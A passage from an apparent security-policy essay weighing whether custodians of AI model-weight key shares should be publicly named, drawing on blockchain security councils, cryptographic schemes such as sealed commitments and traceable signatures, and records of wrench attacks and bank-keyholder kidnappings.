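If the board had five members, there would be eight different shares, however many outsiders took part. Members of an outside group would hold copies of the same share for reliability, so ten people in group B could do no more than one could alone. If the whole board disappeared, an attacker who wanted to keep using a stolen signing key would have to silence every member of one outside group, without knowing who belongs to it.

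The shares can only revoke the signing key, not sign anything, so a dishonest quorum could not pass off a fake copy of Tails as real. At worst, it could revoke a key that was still good, and users would be unable to check the signatures on new copies until the project published another key and people came to trust it. That would be a nuisance, but the project could recover, whereas releasing a model's weights is irreversible.

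The outsiders also have no power over the board. Three board members can revoke the key at any time, and the outsiders are there only in case too few board members remain. The public therefore gains little by checking whether the outsiders are independent of the board, and Tails loses almost nothing by keeping their names secret. The main purpose of weight custodians, by contrast, is to be independent enough to refuse the developer.

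Tails had marked the page as obsolete by March 2025 and planned to simplify or remove the scheme. The design is still a useful example of secrecy, including where that secrecy fails.

### Custodians who don't know each other

One goal of the Tails design is to make it hard for outsiders to revoke the key while the board is still functioning. A member of group B who wanted to do so would need two more shares, and he would not know who has them. He could ask the other holders through a mailing list, but every holder subscribes to it, including the board, so the board would learn of his plan.

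The secrecy has two gaps. When someone joins a group, an existing member sends them the share, so those two people learn about each other. The page acknowledges this as regrettable, but the leak is fairly harmless because both people have the same share and cannot combine anything. The mailing list is a bigger problem. The design puts someone who hosts it in group B, C or D to keep it running, and whoever runs a mailing list can normally see its subscribers. One outsider could therefore have the addresses of all the others.

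Custodians who have never met are also easier to fool. Kacsmar and colleagues consider participants who impersonate others or trick them into giving up their shares, and they list authentication between participants among the practical problems that textbook schemes leave out. An impostor could write, "I'm the custodian of seat 3, please send your share." Giving each seat a verification key would solve this without revealing names, if custodians checked the signature every time, including in an emergency.

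The larger weakness is that separating custodians does not stop someone who knows all of them. An executive with the list could approach three custodians one at a time, and none would know that the others had been approached. Custodians who knew each other could talk about it and find out.

A quorum of custodians that conspired on its own to steal model weights would need help from inside the company unless it had the encrypted file, which is a bigger obstacle for weights than for most secrets. Keeping custodians from knowing one another therefore works best against plots among custodians alone, such as a blocking group withholding its shares for ransom, but it may make a plot led by the developer easier to hide. A developer worried mainly about its own leaders should probably let custodians know one another, even if nobody outside knows who they are.

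### Someone has to keep the list

The first objection to secrecy is that the names can never be completely secret. The Tails board knows who belongs to each group. Under the Ethereum procedures, a coordinator sees the signers' faces. At an AI developer, the leaders, the lawyers who wrote the contracts, the payroll office and the travel staff would know the names. Some custodians would tell their spouses, and staff at a key ceremony would meet them in person.

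Secrecy would barely slow an outside thief if the developer keeps the list of custodians in the same systems as the encrypted weights. By the time the thief has copied the weights, they have probably been inside those systems for a while, and a list of five names is much smaller and would normally have less protection. Even without a formal list, five identical payments a year in the company's accounts would be enough to identify the custodians.

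Secrecy helps more against an attacker who wants to stop the custodians from unlocking the weights, because that attacker doesn't need a copy of the encrypted file. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the names and addresses of three custodians are enough for someone who wants to hold the developer to ransom or stop it from recovering its backup. Secrecy also helps against a con artist who wants custodians to approve what looks like a routine transfer, because the developer's own staff would then supply the file.

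Custodians' names become harder to keep secret over time. The Ethereum procedures require signers to rehearse every quarter if they don't sign more often than that, and to be ready to review an emergency request within 24 hours. Quarterly rehearsals add up to 40 in ten years, and somebody could notice any of them. Custodians who meet in person leave more traces, since five people who fly to the same city on the same dates twice a year form a pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about elicitation, in which an attacker draws out a secret from custodians through friendly talk, citing a 2025 training aid from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

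To see how quickly this could add up, suppose that each of five custodians has a 5 percent chance of becoming identifiable each year. The figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The chance that an attacker could identify at least three of them is

| Years in post | Chance that three or more are identifiable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 32% |

Secrecy is very effective at first because three names are required, but its protection fades over time. The calculation assumes that custodians are identified independently of one another. If the whole list also had a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, the chance of such a leak within ten years would be about 18 percent.

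A developer can replace a custodian whose name has come out, but it also has to make the old shares useless. Kacsmar and colleagues describe a technique called proactive secret sharing, in which the holders regularly update their shares without changing the secret. Take the 3-of-5 scheme with a key of 20, where the shares were 30, 48, 74, 108 and 150. To refresh them, the custodians add a second random curve that is zero at x = 0, say 5x + 2x². The new shares are 37, 66, 107, 160 and 225, and any three of them still give 20. A thief who stole the first share before the change, and the third and fifth after it, would get

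(15 × 30 − 10 × 107 + 3 × 225) ÷ 8 = 6.875

which is not the key. An attacker therefore has to reach three custodians between one refresh and the next, and cannot collect shares at leisure as names trickle out.

Reissuing shares only works if custodians destroy their old ones. Tails, which reissues shares when it removes someone, asks the remaining holders to delete their previous shares and keeps track of who has done so. It sensibly points out in its invitation that losing a share is better than having a forgotten copy somewhere. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three custodians must delete their old shares before the remaining two are useless.

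Secrecy is therefore easier to keep when terms are short, which conflicts with the idea of custodians who have a long-standing reputation to protect. Custodians would be hard to keep hidden for the sixteen years that some of ICANN's have served. Short terms also create a risk, because retired custodians still know how the scheme works and may know who else was in it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added former employees to RAND's list of attack routes because of what they know. If a developer replaced all five custodians after five years, ten people would have held shares by the sixth year, and secrecy would depend on all ten keeping quiet.

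## Naming custodians to some people and not to others

People who check on custodians want different facts from people who attack them. A reporter who suspects a custodian is a stand-in wants to know who employs and funds them and when they took the seat, while a kidnapper wants a name and an address. A developer could publish the employer, the funding and the dates, and give the name and address only to an auditor, or to nobody. But an employer and a country are sometimes enough to find the person. The risk depends on exactly what the developer publishes, and three blockchain networks have made different choices.

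### The organisation but not the person

Base, a rollup started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, needs nine of twelve approvals to change its code. Coinbase holds one seat and outsiders hold eleven. On the roster for February 2026, five outsiders are individuals, listed by name or online handle, and six are organisations. For each organisation, Base gives the organisation's name, a blockchain address and the country of the person who signs for it, but withholds that person's name "to protect personal privacy and to enhance security".

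Outsiders can still work out a good deal without the six hidden names. Five of the eleven outside signers are in the United States, and Coinbase is American too, so American courts can reach six of the twelve seats. That is too few to force a change but more than the four needed to block one. The roster also shows business ties. Four of the six organisations run products on Base (an exchange, a lender, a restaurant loyalty scheme and a photo app). One of the individuals used to work on Coinbase's legal team, and another was a core contributor to Base. Counting Coinbase, seven seats have some connection, two short of the nine needed to make a change. A connection doesn't mean that anyone votes as told, and Base openly asks members for "strong alignment" with its mission. But people would want to run this kind of check on custodians of weights.

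An attacker can use the same facts to narrow down who holds a key. A small photo app with a signer in the United States may have only a few employees who could hold it, whereas a large bank has hundreds. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits blockchain code, noted in its *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* that naming an organisation exposes its staff to deception, but that organisations usually have more resources than individuals to protect someone under threat.

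The arrangement can fail unnoticed when an organisation changes its signer. If a departing employee hands the signing device to a colleague, neither the address nor the roster changes. If an employee loses the device, the address changes even though the signer is the same. Base has members sign a message at regular intervals, which proves only that somebody still controls the key. It also requires background checks, but doesn't say who runs them.

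L2BEAT's disclosure rule doesn't close this gap, because it requires the identities or pseudonyms of a council's "participants", and an organisation can be a participant. Base reports that it meets Stage 1 with six signers unnamed.

### Handles, with a career attached

Arbitrum's council also has twelve members and needs nine approvals. In about March 2025, OpenZeppelin, which disclosed that it had a seat on the council, proposed limiting pseudonymous members to three and writing that limit into the network's constitution.

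OpenZeppelin's reasons had more to do with who controls a candidate than with the candidate's name. Identity checks cannot rule out that a candidate is acting for someone else, so OpenZeppelin wanted voters to judge candidates by their skill, commitment and record. A pseudonymous candidate can have an excellent record, but voters can't easily tell whether somebody else directs that candidate. OpenZeppelin listed invented personas among the ways to infiltrate a council.

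OpenZeppelin didn't explain why it chose three. It probably chose that number because blocking a decision takes four members, so three pseudonymous members could not block one alone even if they were all the same person. But the council would then have only ten real members, and the person with three seats could reach nine signatures with six others. That is seven of ten members, or 70 percent, and L2BEAT requires 75. The council would also fall short if one person held two seats, because eight of eleven members could then reach nine signatures.

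Arbitrum has not adopted the cap. In Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP*, the 2025 proposal that opened a reform of council elections, the foundation moved most of OpenZeppelin's other topics to a separate discussion, saying they would not affect the constitution or the election software. The cap would have affected the constitution, but it never reached the ballot. The DAO, the token holders who govern the network, approved the reform in August 2026, according to Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*. The reform lengthened terms from one year to two, and its other changes concerned nominations and signing keys. The current constitution, Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, recommends electing no more than three people linked to one organisation, so that no organisation can control or veto a vote, but it sets no limit on pseudonyms.

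In practice, Arbitrum's handles hide very little. When the Arbitrum Foundation (2026) announced the six members elected that spring, it listed three by handle. It described DZack23 as a former senior engineer at Offchain, yoav.eth as a security researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, and bartek.eth as the co-founder of L2BEAT. Anyone can look up who founded L2BEAT. Voters can also learn what they most need to know from the descriptions, such as that DZack23 used to work for Offchain, the company that built the network. The foundation also named the person who represents Certora, a security firm with a seat, whereas Base would not have.

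Arbitrum Foundation's *March 2026 Security Council Election* (2026) gave the foundation two weeks to check twelve candidates against legal requirements and the constitution's rules. The foundation may revise its compliance policy before each election. It knows the candidates' legal identities, while voters know their handles and careers, so voters have to trust the foundation to have matched the two correctly.

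Outsiders also have to trust the foundation when keys change. Under the reform, a member can replace their own signing key after an 18-day delay, during which the council can veto the change. In Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the foundation expects members to announce such changes on the public forum and promises to confirm them. Outsiders can see the new address, but they have only the foundation's word that the same person controls it. Some voters also asked for regular reports on the council's activity. Entropy, a delegate who votes on behalf of token holders, objected that "transparency cuts both ways here" because recurring detail about key management and internal operations would help attackers.

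Entropy's objection is reasonable for operational detail, which can help someone time an attack and does little to show whether a member is independent. It is weaker for a member's employer or funding. OpenZeppelin's guide to security councils, which Lewellen, a member of Arbitrum's council, co-wrote, makes a similar distinction. It recommends publishing thresholds, terms, selection criteria and, "where appropriate", identities, while keeping detailed logs of drills and decisions private.

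A developer that allowed pseudonymous custodians would need a stricter cap than OpenZeppelin's, because it would have to count its own seats too. To be safe, the in-house and pseudonymous seats together must number fewer than the threshold *k*, so that they cannot form a quorum. With two in-house seats and a threshold of three, no custodian could be pseudonymous.

### Eighty-seven companies and fifteen keys

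Liquid, a network that lets people move bitcoin faster and more privately, makes its members public but doesn't reveal which of them hold keys. The members are companies, and the Liquid Federation publicly announces new ones. Fifteen members each run a device called a functionary, which holds one key to the wallet containing the network's bitcoin, and eleven must sign to release any. *What is a Liquid Network functionary?* (updated May 2026), from Blockstream, which built Liquid, describes the devices as dispersed around the world but doesn't say who runs them. The Liquid Federation's account of its security mentions "15 independent functionary operators" and doesn't name them either. Blockstream's *What are the different types of participants in the Liquid Network?* explains that members connect to the devices over Tor, software that hides where a computer is.

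This makes an attack more expensive. There were 87 members in May 2026, according to *Liquid Federation*, an entry in an online Bitcoin reference. An attacker who had no idea which of them held keys, and went through the members at random, would on average have to compromise

11 × (87 + 1) ÷ (15 + 1) ≈ 60

companies before reaching eleven keyholders. But attackers can guess. If all fifteen came from the 23 companies that launched the network in 2018, the average would fall to 16 or 17.

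Because of this protection, outsiders can check almost none of what they might want to. They can look into all 87 companies, but they can't tell whether eleven of the fifteen keyholders share an investor or a government. Liquid is open about other things. In *Expanding Transparency*, Liquid Federation announced that the software its keyholders run was now open source.

In September 2026, an attacker exploited a bug in the shared software, and the keyholders' machines signed away about 3,996 bitcoin, although no one had stolen a key. The attacker returned 3,400 the next day. Hiding the operators made no difference because the bug affected every machine. According to the reference entry, Blockstream also holds emergency keys that can spend the bitcoin if the network stops for about 28 days. A list of the fifteen operators would not reveal that access, and a developer that disclosed its custodians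 would likewise have to say who could open the weights if the custodians were gone.

A developer could copy Liquid by publishing the names of fifty vetted people and saying that five of them hold shares. An attacker choosing at random would need to target about 25 people on average to reach three keyholders. But the other forty-five would be decoys, and a kidnapped decoy would have no share to hand over. That seems hard to justify unless all fifty understood the risk, and perhaps not even then.

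### Giving the list to an auditor

An auditor could keep the register of custodians and publish only a statement about it. A useful statement would be specific:

> On 1 October, five different people held the five shares, and each of them proved it to us. None has worked for the company, owned its stock or taken its money in the past five years. No two live in the same country. One of the five is new since April.

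Anyone can compare this statement with the previous one and ask about the seat that changed, but nobody outside can confirm that the statement is true. An attacker learns how many countries are involved and, more usefully, which firm has the list.

The auditor's independence then matters as much as the custodians'. A firm that the developer hires and can dismiss has a reason to overlook problems, so somebody else should choose it. A body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already approves the company's external reviewers, could do so. The developer could also divide the register, giving one firm the names and declarations of interest and another the home addresses, so that a break-in at either would expose less. The weakest version is for the company to keep the only list. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes Scroll, a rollup that has since dissolved its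 council, doing this with internal documents.

A regulator would be harder for the developer to dismiss than an auditor, and could demand documents that an auditor can only request. But giving a regulator the names would also tell the government whom to pressure if it wanted the weights.

### Names that come out later

Custodians could also serve in secret and be named when their terms end. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, did something close to this by accident. In 2016 it needed a set of starting numbers, and creating them also produced a secret that would let its holder counterfeit coins undetected. Six people each generated one part of the secret and destroyed it. One of them took part as "John Dobbertin", and in April 2022 the public learned that he was Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked documents about American surveillance.

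The pseudonym did little harm to Zcash's users, because a forger needed all six parts. Anyone who trusted just one of the five named participants did not need to know who the sixth was. But two honest custodians of a 3-of-5 key cannot stop the other three. Zcash had also replaced the numbers from 2016 long before Snowden's name came out in 2022. By then nobody had much to gain from finding him, and nobody could have done much if he had turned out to be a stand-in.

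That delay is the main problem for weights. If the public learns in 2032 that a custodian in 2028 was the chief executive's business partner, a copy stolen in 2028 will have been circulating for years. Delayed naming deters people who care about their reputations and lets others judge how well the developer chose its custodians. It also helps attackers, because former custodians can identify people they served with, and their backgrounds suggest where the developer recruits. If the custodians refresh their shares whenever someone leaves, as the previous section described, at least the retired custodian has nothing worth taking.

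A developer that promises to publish names later could also forget, or could substitute a more respectable name for the true one. A sealed commitment prevents the substitution.

### A sealed name, step by step

A commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open early or alter. Suppose an auditor seals the name of a custodian, whom we'll call Maria Lopez.

1. The auditor writes a record: "Seat 3, Maria Lopez, from 1 March 2027."
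2. The auditor's computer draws a random number *r*, 256 bits long, and adds it to the end of the record.
3. The computer runs the result through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a text with one letter changed gives an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. In symbols, *c* = H(record, *r*).
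4. The auditor publishes *c* next to seat 3, with the date. Lopez and the auditor both keep the record and *r*.
5. When her term ends, the auditor publishes the record and *r*. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with *c*.

The auditor can't swap in a different name at step 5, because that would require a second record and number with the same code. Even someone who planned the fraud from the start and searched for any two records with the same code would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a 256-bit hash.

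The random number *r* is there because names are easy to guess. Without it, an attacker could hash a record for every plausible custodian and see which one gives *c*. A laptop could test 10,000 people in well under a second. Testing everyone alive, with a thousand variations of spelling and date for each, would mean hashing about eight trillion records, which would take 13 minutes on a graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second. With *r* included, the attacker would also have to guess a 256-bit number for each name, which is infeasible. Each seat needs its own random number, because otherwise opening one envelope would make the names in the others guessable.

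If the code for seat 3 changes in June, everyone can see that the record changed, and the company can't later claim that the seat kept the same custodian. This works only if the auditor reseals a record solely when the custodian changes, because sealing the same name with a new *r* also produces a new code. An unchanged code doesn't prove that Lopez still has the share, since she could have given it to someone else.

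Outsiders can't tell from the codes whether custodians are independent, because the code for a respected engineer looks as random as the code for the chief executive's cousin. They also can't tell whether one person holds three seats, because records with different seat numbers produce unrelated codes. A commitment can also be made to a false record, so it should include the custodian's signed acceptance of the role.

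Sealing works better with an auditor's statement. The auditor would vouch for the person behind each published code, and when the envelopes open, the public could see whether the auditor had been careless. Custodians who kept their own *r* could also open their envelopes early. Someone in Lopez's position who wanted to raise an alarm could prove that she had held seat 3 since March, and readers could judge her by her history. But she could also prove it to a briber, who might otherwise suspect that an anonymous person offering to sell a share was a fraud.

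### Custodians the company cannot identify

Under all of these arrangements, the company's leaders could still know the names. An outside body, such as a foundation or a professional association, could recruit the custodians and keep their identities from the company.

The cryptography for this is fairly ordinary. The custodians jointly create a public key that locks the weights and a private key that unlocks them. Each custodian gets a share of the private key, and nobody ever has the whole. The company receives only the public key, which lets it lock its weights as often as it likes without meeting the custodians. When it wants to open a backup, it sends the request and its reasons to the outside body, which passes them on to the custodians and returns their answers.

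If only an outside body knew who the custodians were, executives could pressure that body but not the custodians. The public could examine the body's leaders, funding and rules for choosing custodians, but would have to take its word about the people chosen. An attacker would target its office, which has the list. Its leaders could also appoint their friends, so the arrangement moves the risk of capture from the company to the outside body. That may still be an improvement if the body has no use for the weights and the company does not choose its leaders.

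The practical problems are harder to solve. Custodians who can't visit the company or question its staff would have to judge requests from documents alone. The body would have to pay them without the company seeing who received the money. And whenever the company had the weights decrypted, it could abandon the scheme by copying them and encrypting the copy with its own key.

### Signatures that only a tracer can identify

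Cryptographers have also worked on hiding which keyholders approved an action. Ordinary shared accounts show everyone which keys signed, while threshold signatures hide this even after a theft. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes a compromise in which the public can confirm that enough signers approved but not which ones, while a designated tracer with a secret key can identify them.

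In outline, each approving signer produces a signature, and a party called the combiner collects the signatures and encrypts them so that only the tracer can open them. The combiner then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted package contains valid signatures from at least *k* registered signers without revealing the signatures.

Using a tracer would protect weight custodians who approve or refuse a request. L2BEAT describes a cruder protection in Arbitrum's council, where signatures are visible but nobody can tell whether a member who did not sign objected or was unavailable. With a tracer, outsiders would not learn who signed either. In a 3-of-5 scheme, they would know only that one of sixteen possible quorums had acted. But an executive who had personally heard two custodians refuse could still work out that the other three had signed.

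The scheme covers signatures, but opening a file takes a key. Three custodians with ordinary shares could rebuild the key without signing anything, leaving the tracer no way to identify them. The developer would therefore need a tamper-resistant device that releases the key only when it receives a valid group signature. The company could not be the tracer or the combiner, since both see who signed. The rules would also have to state when the tracer may identify signers, for example after an unlocking that an auditor found unjustified. Dividing the tracer's own key among several people would help, because a thief who obtained the whole key could identify the signers of every past approval.

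### Committees that nobody can find in advance

An attacker can't tell whom to bribe if the custodians are anonymous and change every few hours. *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (Benhamouda et al., 2020) shows how a large group could guard a secret this way. At any moment a small committee holds shares of the secret, and nobody else knows who its members are until they act.

A private lottery picks some participants as nominators. Each nominator chooses a future shareholder at random and publishes a fresh key that only the chosen person can use, without revealing whose it is. The current committee encrypts new shares to these keys. Sending the shares reveals who the committee members are, but by then they have erased their old shares and have nothing left to steal. *YOSO* (2021), by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, extended the idea from keeping a secret to computing with it. The name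 stands for "you only speak once", because each member sends only one message.

No one keeps a list of the committee's members, which removes the main objection to secrecy. The price is a requirement that most of the participants be honest, by a wide margin. Suppose a fraction *f* of them are corrupt. Corrupt nominators choose accomplices, and honest nominators choose a corrupt person by chance with probability *f*, so the corrupt share of the committee is about

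*f* + (1 − *f*) × *f* = 2*f* − *f*²

If 10 percent of participants are corrupt, about 19 percent of the committee is corrupt. If 25 percent of participants are corrupt, 44 percent of the committee is. Once more than 29 percent of participants are corrupt, so is a majority of the committee.

Small committees are too risky. If 10 percent of participants were corrupt, a five-person committee would have three or more corrupt members about 5 percent of the time. If the committee changed every day, an attacker could expect a corrupt quorum within about three weeks. With 101 members and a threshold of 51, the chance of a corrupt majority is below one in a billion for each committee. A developer would therefore need a pool of hundreds or thousands of participants, each vetted individually so that an attacker couldn't join under many names. It could publish the whole pool, as Liquid does with its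 members, because the list would reveal little about who held a share on a given day.

The bigger obstacle is that custodians are supposed to use judgement. A computer can receive a share, pass it on and erase it several times a day, but a person can't evaluate a request to move model weights on that schedule or discuss it with colleagues whose names they don't know. The hidden committees could guard the key and release it only when a separate panel of people decides they should. The committees would then be hard to threaten, but someone would still have to decide whether to name the panel.

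The table shows who would learn which person holds a share or, for traceable signatures, which person approved a request. It assumes that each arrangement works as intended and that a network's operators know its signers unless evidence shows otherwise.

| Form | Company or network operator | Fellow custodians | Auditor or other overseer | Government could order names from | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
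| Organisation named (Base) | Probably all names | Probably all names | None described | The operator or the organisation | Organisation, country, address |
| Handle and career (Arbitrum) | Legal names, through the foundation | Handles and careers | The foundation itself | The foundation | Handles and careers |
| Group named (Liquid) | Probably which 15 | Probably which 15 | None described | The operator or members | All members, but not which 15 |
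| Auditor's register | All, unless the auditor recruits | Optional | All names | The auditor | The auditor's statement |
| Delayed naming | All names | Optional | All names, if there is one | The company | Names after the term ends |
| Sealed commitment | All, unless the auditor recruits | Optional | All names | The auditor or the company | A code now, a name on opening |
| Chosen by an outside body | None | The body decides | All names, held by the body | The body | The body's rules and leaders |
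| Traceable signatures | That a quorum approved | That a quorum approved | Who approved, if the tracer looks | The tracer | That a quorum approved |
| Hidden committees | The pool | The pool | The pool | Nobody, before members act | The pool, then members once they act |

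## How attackers find keyholders, and what publication adds

An attacker has to learn who a custodian is, where to find them, and sometimes when they will be on duty. A published list reveals who they are. How much danger that adds depends on how hard it would otherwise be to identify them, so the relevant question about past attacks is how the attackers learned whom to approach.

There is no known attack on a custodian of AI weights, since no developer is known to use outside custodians. The closest comparisons are attacks on cryptocurrency owners, bank staff with vault keys, and signers of shared accounts. Attackers stood to gain something different from each group, which limits the comparison.

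### Two counts of the same attacks

Criminals sometimes steal cryptocurrency by threatening its owner instead of hacking. The industry calls this a wrench attack, after a web comic about using a five-dollar wrench to force someone to reveal a password. CertiK (2026), a company that audits blockchain code, counted 52 such attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted 46 in the same period, 12 of which led to a payment. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports this as a 26 percent success rate.

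| First half of 2026 | CertiK | Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks worldwide | 52 | 46 |
| Attacks in France | 33 | 30 |
| Home invasions | 20 | About 17 (37%) |
| Kidnappings | 16 | About 24 (52%) |
| Money, including failed demands | $124 million | $107 million |
| Money victims actually lost | No separate figure | Over $30 million |

The firms disagree mostly about labels. When a gang forces its way into a house and holds a family there, some trackers call it a home invasion, while Chainalysis may call it a kidnapping. The Block reports that about six of Chainalysis's kidnappings would count as home invasions under the other rule. Chainalysis would then have roughly 23 home invasions and 18 kidnappings, so home invasions would be 56 percent of the two categories combined, the same as in CertiK's count. The firms' totals differ by only six. Some of that difference may arise because CertiK's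 definition also covers forcing someone to reveal a password or to put pressure on a third party, while Chainalysis's figures concern attempted thefts.

CertiK's most alarming figure, a rise in home invasions from 1 to 20, probably exaggerates the change. Chainalysis puts home invasions at 14 percent of attacks in 2025 and 37 percent in 2026, a large rise but far less than twentyfold. Break-ins aren't new. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024), the main academic study of the subject, analysed 105 attacks that newspapers reported between 2014 and 2023. Burglary was the most common kind, with 38 cases (36 percent).

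The growth in France also looks smaller in official figures. From 2025 to 2026, CertiK's count there rose 230 percent, from 10 to 33, while the interior minister's rose 71 percent, from 45 to 77. CertiK counts only attacks it can verify from public sources, so its total was 22 percent of the minister's in 2025 and 43 percent in 2026. Some of the apparent surge probably reflects better press coverage.

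These counts also keep changing after publication. CertiK's *2026 Wrench Attacks Overview* (2026) counted 34 attacks from January to April, but by July the company's count for those four months had risen to 43. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) notes that many cases stay unknown to the public until investigators finish. For 2024, Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin enthusiast who keeps a public list of attacks, counted 24, according to Fortune (2025), while CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* implies about 41. It's safe to say that these attacks are becoming more common and that nobody knows the number to within a factor of two.

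### How the victims became known

Ordekian and colleagues recorded how the attacker knew the victim only where a news article reported it. The victim was a cryptocurrency professional or a public figure in 27 of the 105 attacks, and the attacker knew the victim personally in 11. About 25 happened at meetings the victim had arranged to trade coins in person. Even if none of these groups overlap, they account for only about 63 attacks, leaving at least about 42 with no record of how the attacker found the victim.

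Public figures are a small fraction of cryptocurrency owners, so 27 in 105 sounds like a lot. Suppose that one owner in a thousand is publicly known (an invented figure). Then known owners suffer attacks at

(27 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (78 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 346

times the rate of other owners. That can't all be the effect of having a public name. Well-known owners tend to be richer, and newspapers are likelier to report an attack on them. If each of those factors were worth ten, the ratio would fall to about 3.5. But if one owner in a hundred were publicly known, it would start at 34, and the same corrections would take it below 1. The study is good evidence that criminals use public profiles, but it can't show how much a public profile adds to the danger.

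Interviews by Ordekian and colleagues also suggest that being publicly known raises the risk of attack, but they have the same weakness as the earlier evidence. Ten people described 11 attacks, and the attackers had deliberately chosen every victim. Two interviewees had been attacked more than once, and suggested that this was partly because they were public figures and early adopters. Eight of the ten advised keeping a low profile. However, victims had reported only two of the 11 attacks to the police, and unreported robberies of private people don't reach newspapers.

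In several recent French cases, attackers did not need a secret list to know that the target, or the target's son or daughter, worked in crypto, because that person's position was public knowledge. Kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, in January 2025, and French commandos freed him after two days. In February 2026, police arrested three suspects over a botched home invasion aimed at the head of Binance France. *France is experiencing wave of crypto assault* (Garcia, 2026) reports the arrest of five people accused of dousing an influencer's father with gasoline.

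The larger wave of attacks, however, seems to rely more on confidential records than on public ones. French authorities allege that a tax official near Paris stole files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners in 2024 and sold them to criminals. The files contained names, addresses, telephone numbers and holdings. The authorities made the case public in January 2026, the same month that Waltio, a firm that prepares cryptocurrency tax returns, disclosed a breach affecting about 50,000 users. Chainalysis thinks the stolen tax data is the most likely driver of the French attacks. CertiK describes organisers, often outside France, who buy lists and hire teams of three to five amateurs through messaging apps for a few thousand dollars.

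That explanation is plausible but unproven. The alleged theft was in 2024, yet Chainalysis counted only 19 French attacks in 2025, compared with the 30 in the first half of 2026. CertiK says its data can't show how often attackers use information from insiders, and it also blames French cryptocurrency owners' habit of showing off their wealth. CertiK also has a commercial interest, since the same document advertises a service that helps executives reduce their exposure.

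The French leaks complicate the case both for and against naming custodians. Criminals do act on lists of names, so publishing one could do harm. But the leaked lists were confidential and included home addresses, which no sensible public register would include. A leaked company file with five custodians' addresses would be worse than a public page with only their names.

A name on a list is also less useful for choosing a target than it seems. Victims paid in 67 percent of the attempts that Chainalysis recorded in 2024, 49 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes the fall to indiscriminate attacks in France, which surged and displaced better-planned ones. A stolen tax record shows where a person lived and what they owned in some past year, but not whether they still have the coins or can move them alone. The failed attacks may have been just as frightening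 for the people in the house.

### Relatives, and people who hold their own coins

Attackers increasingly target people close to crypto owners. Chainalysis found this in 25 to 30 percent of cases worldwide by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021, and the French figure was over 40 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026). CertiK puts the share at more than half, counting family members used as leverage as well as direct victims. It says relatives are often easier to find, through social media, company biographies or school references, and have less security training.

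This supports the concern about custodians' families. Leaving out a custodian's address doesn't help much if their spouse has a public profile with a photograph of the front door.

Most of the victims in these statistics held their own coins and were not members of a quorum. Ordekian and colleagues count only attacks on cryptocurrency owners that aim to take the owners' cryptocurrency. In the attacks that CertiK describes at length, attackers forced people to move money they controlled or made families pay a ransom. Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that people who keep valuable coins at home are attractive targets because they can move the coins quickly without a bank, so an attacker needs only to force a transfer.

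A custodian who holds one share of the key to model weights can't open the file alone, and a thief who somehow opened it would still need a buyer. CertiK and Ordekian and colleagues both recommend shared control of cryptocurrency, because a victim who can't move the money alone has less to give up. Neither has data on whether signers of shared accounts are attacked less often.

But attackers act on what they believe. Ordekian and colleagues dispute the idea that people who own little cryptocurrency are safe, because attackers assume that anyone connected with the industry must own some. A hired teenager who has read that a man "holds a key to a superintelligence" may not know that a 3-of-5 threshold means one key is not enough. If a developer publishes names, it should publish the threshold next to them and explain it in plain language.

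Handles and pseudonyms help only until someone links them to a real person. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Traders Seek Out Extra Security as Kidnappings Rise* (2025), criminals search traders' online boasts for clues to the name or address behind a pseudonym.

### Bank keyholders taken hostage

Bank staff are more like weight custodians, because they control access to something that belongs to somebody else. In two of the largest cash robberies in British history, gangs got in by taking keyholders' families hostage.

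The first was at the Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast in December 2004. On a Sunday night, armed men took over the homes of two employees who had keys to the vault and were due on the late shift the next day. They held one employee's parents and brother in the house. They drove the other's wife away and told him they would kill her if he disobeyed. On Monday both men went to work as usual, and the gang left with £26.5 million.

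The prosecutor told the court that "knowing who the keyholders were and the rota was an essential prerequisite", according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*. The gang also asked the senior keyholder about panic buttons and mentioned a lecture on kidnapping that he had attended the week before. Prosecutors accused the other keyholder of being the gang's source, because he drew up the rota and had put himself on the shift. He denied it, and the judge cleared him when the prosecution offered no further evidence, as 4NI's *Northern Bank Trial Collapses* (2008) reported. There is good evidence that the gang had inside knowledge, but that trial did not establish where it came from.

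This is the closest recorded case to an attack on a quorum. The gang needed the two people who would be on duty together and took both on the same night, so a list of keyholders would not have been enough without the rota. For weight custodians, the equivalent of the rota is the date of the next key ceremony. IANA announces its ceremonies in advance, which is reasonable because its credentials never leave the vault, but custodians who carry their shares to a meeting should probably announce the meeting only afterwards.

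Fourteen months later, a gang robbed a Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent. Kent Police say the depot's manager was kidnapped on his way home on 21 February 2006, and seven masked men then stole almost £53 million. Two men dressed as police officers had stopped his car. Others in the same disguise went to his house and told his wife he had been in an accident, which was almost the same story the Belfast gang had used.

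The trial produced an unusually clear account of how the gang found him. In KentOnline's *Planning of £53m raid 'took up to seven months'* (2007), the steps run as follows:

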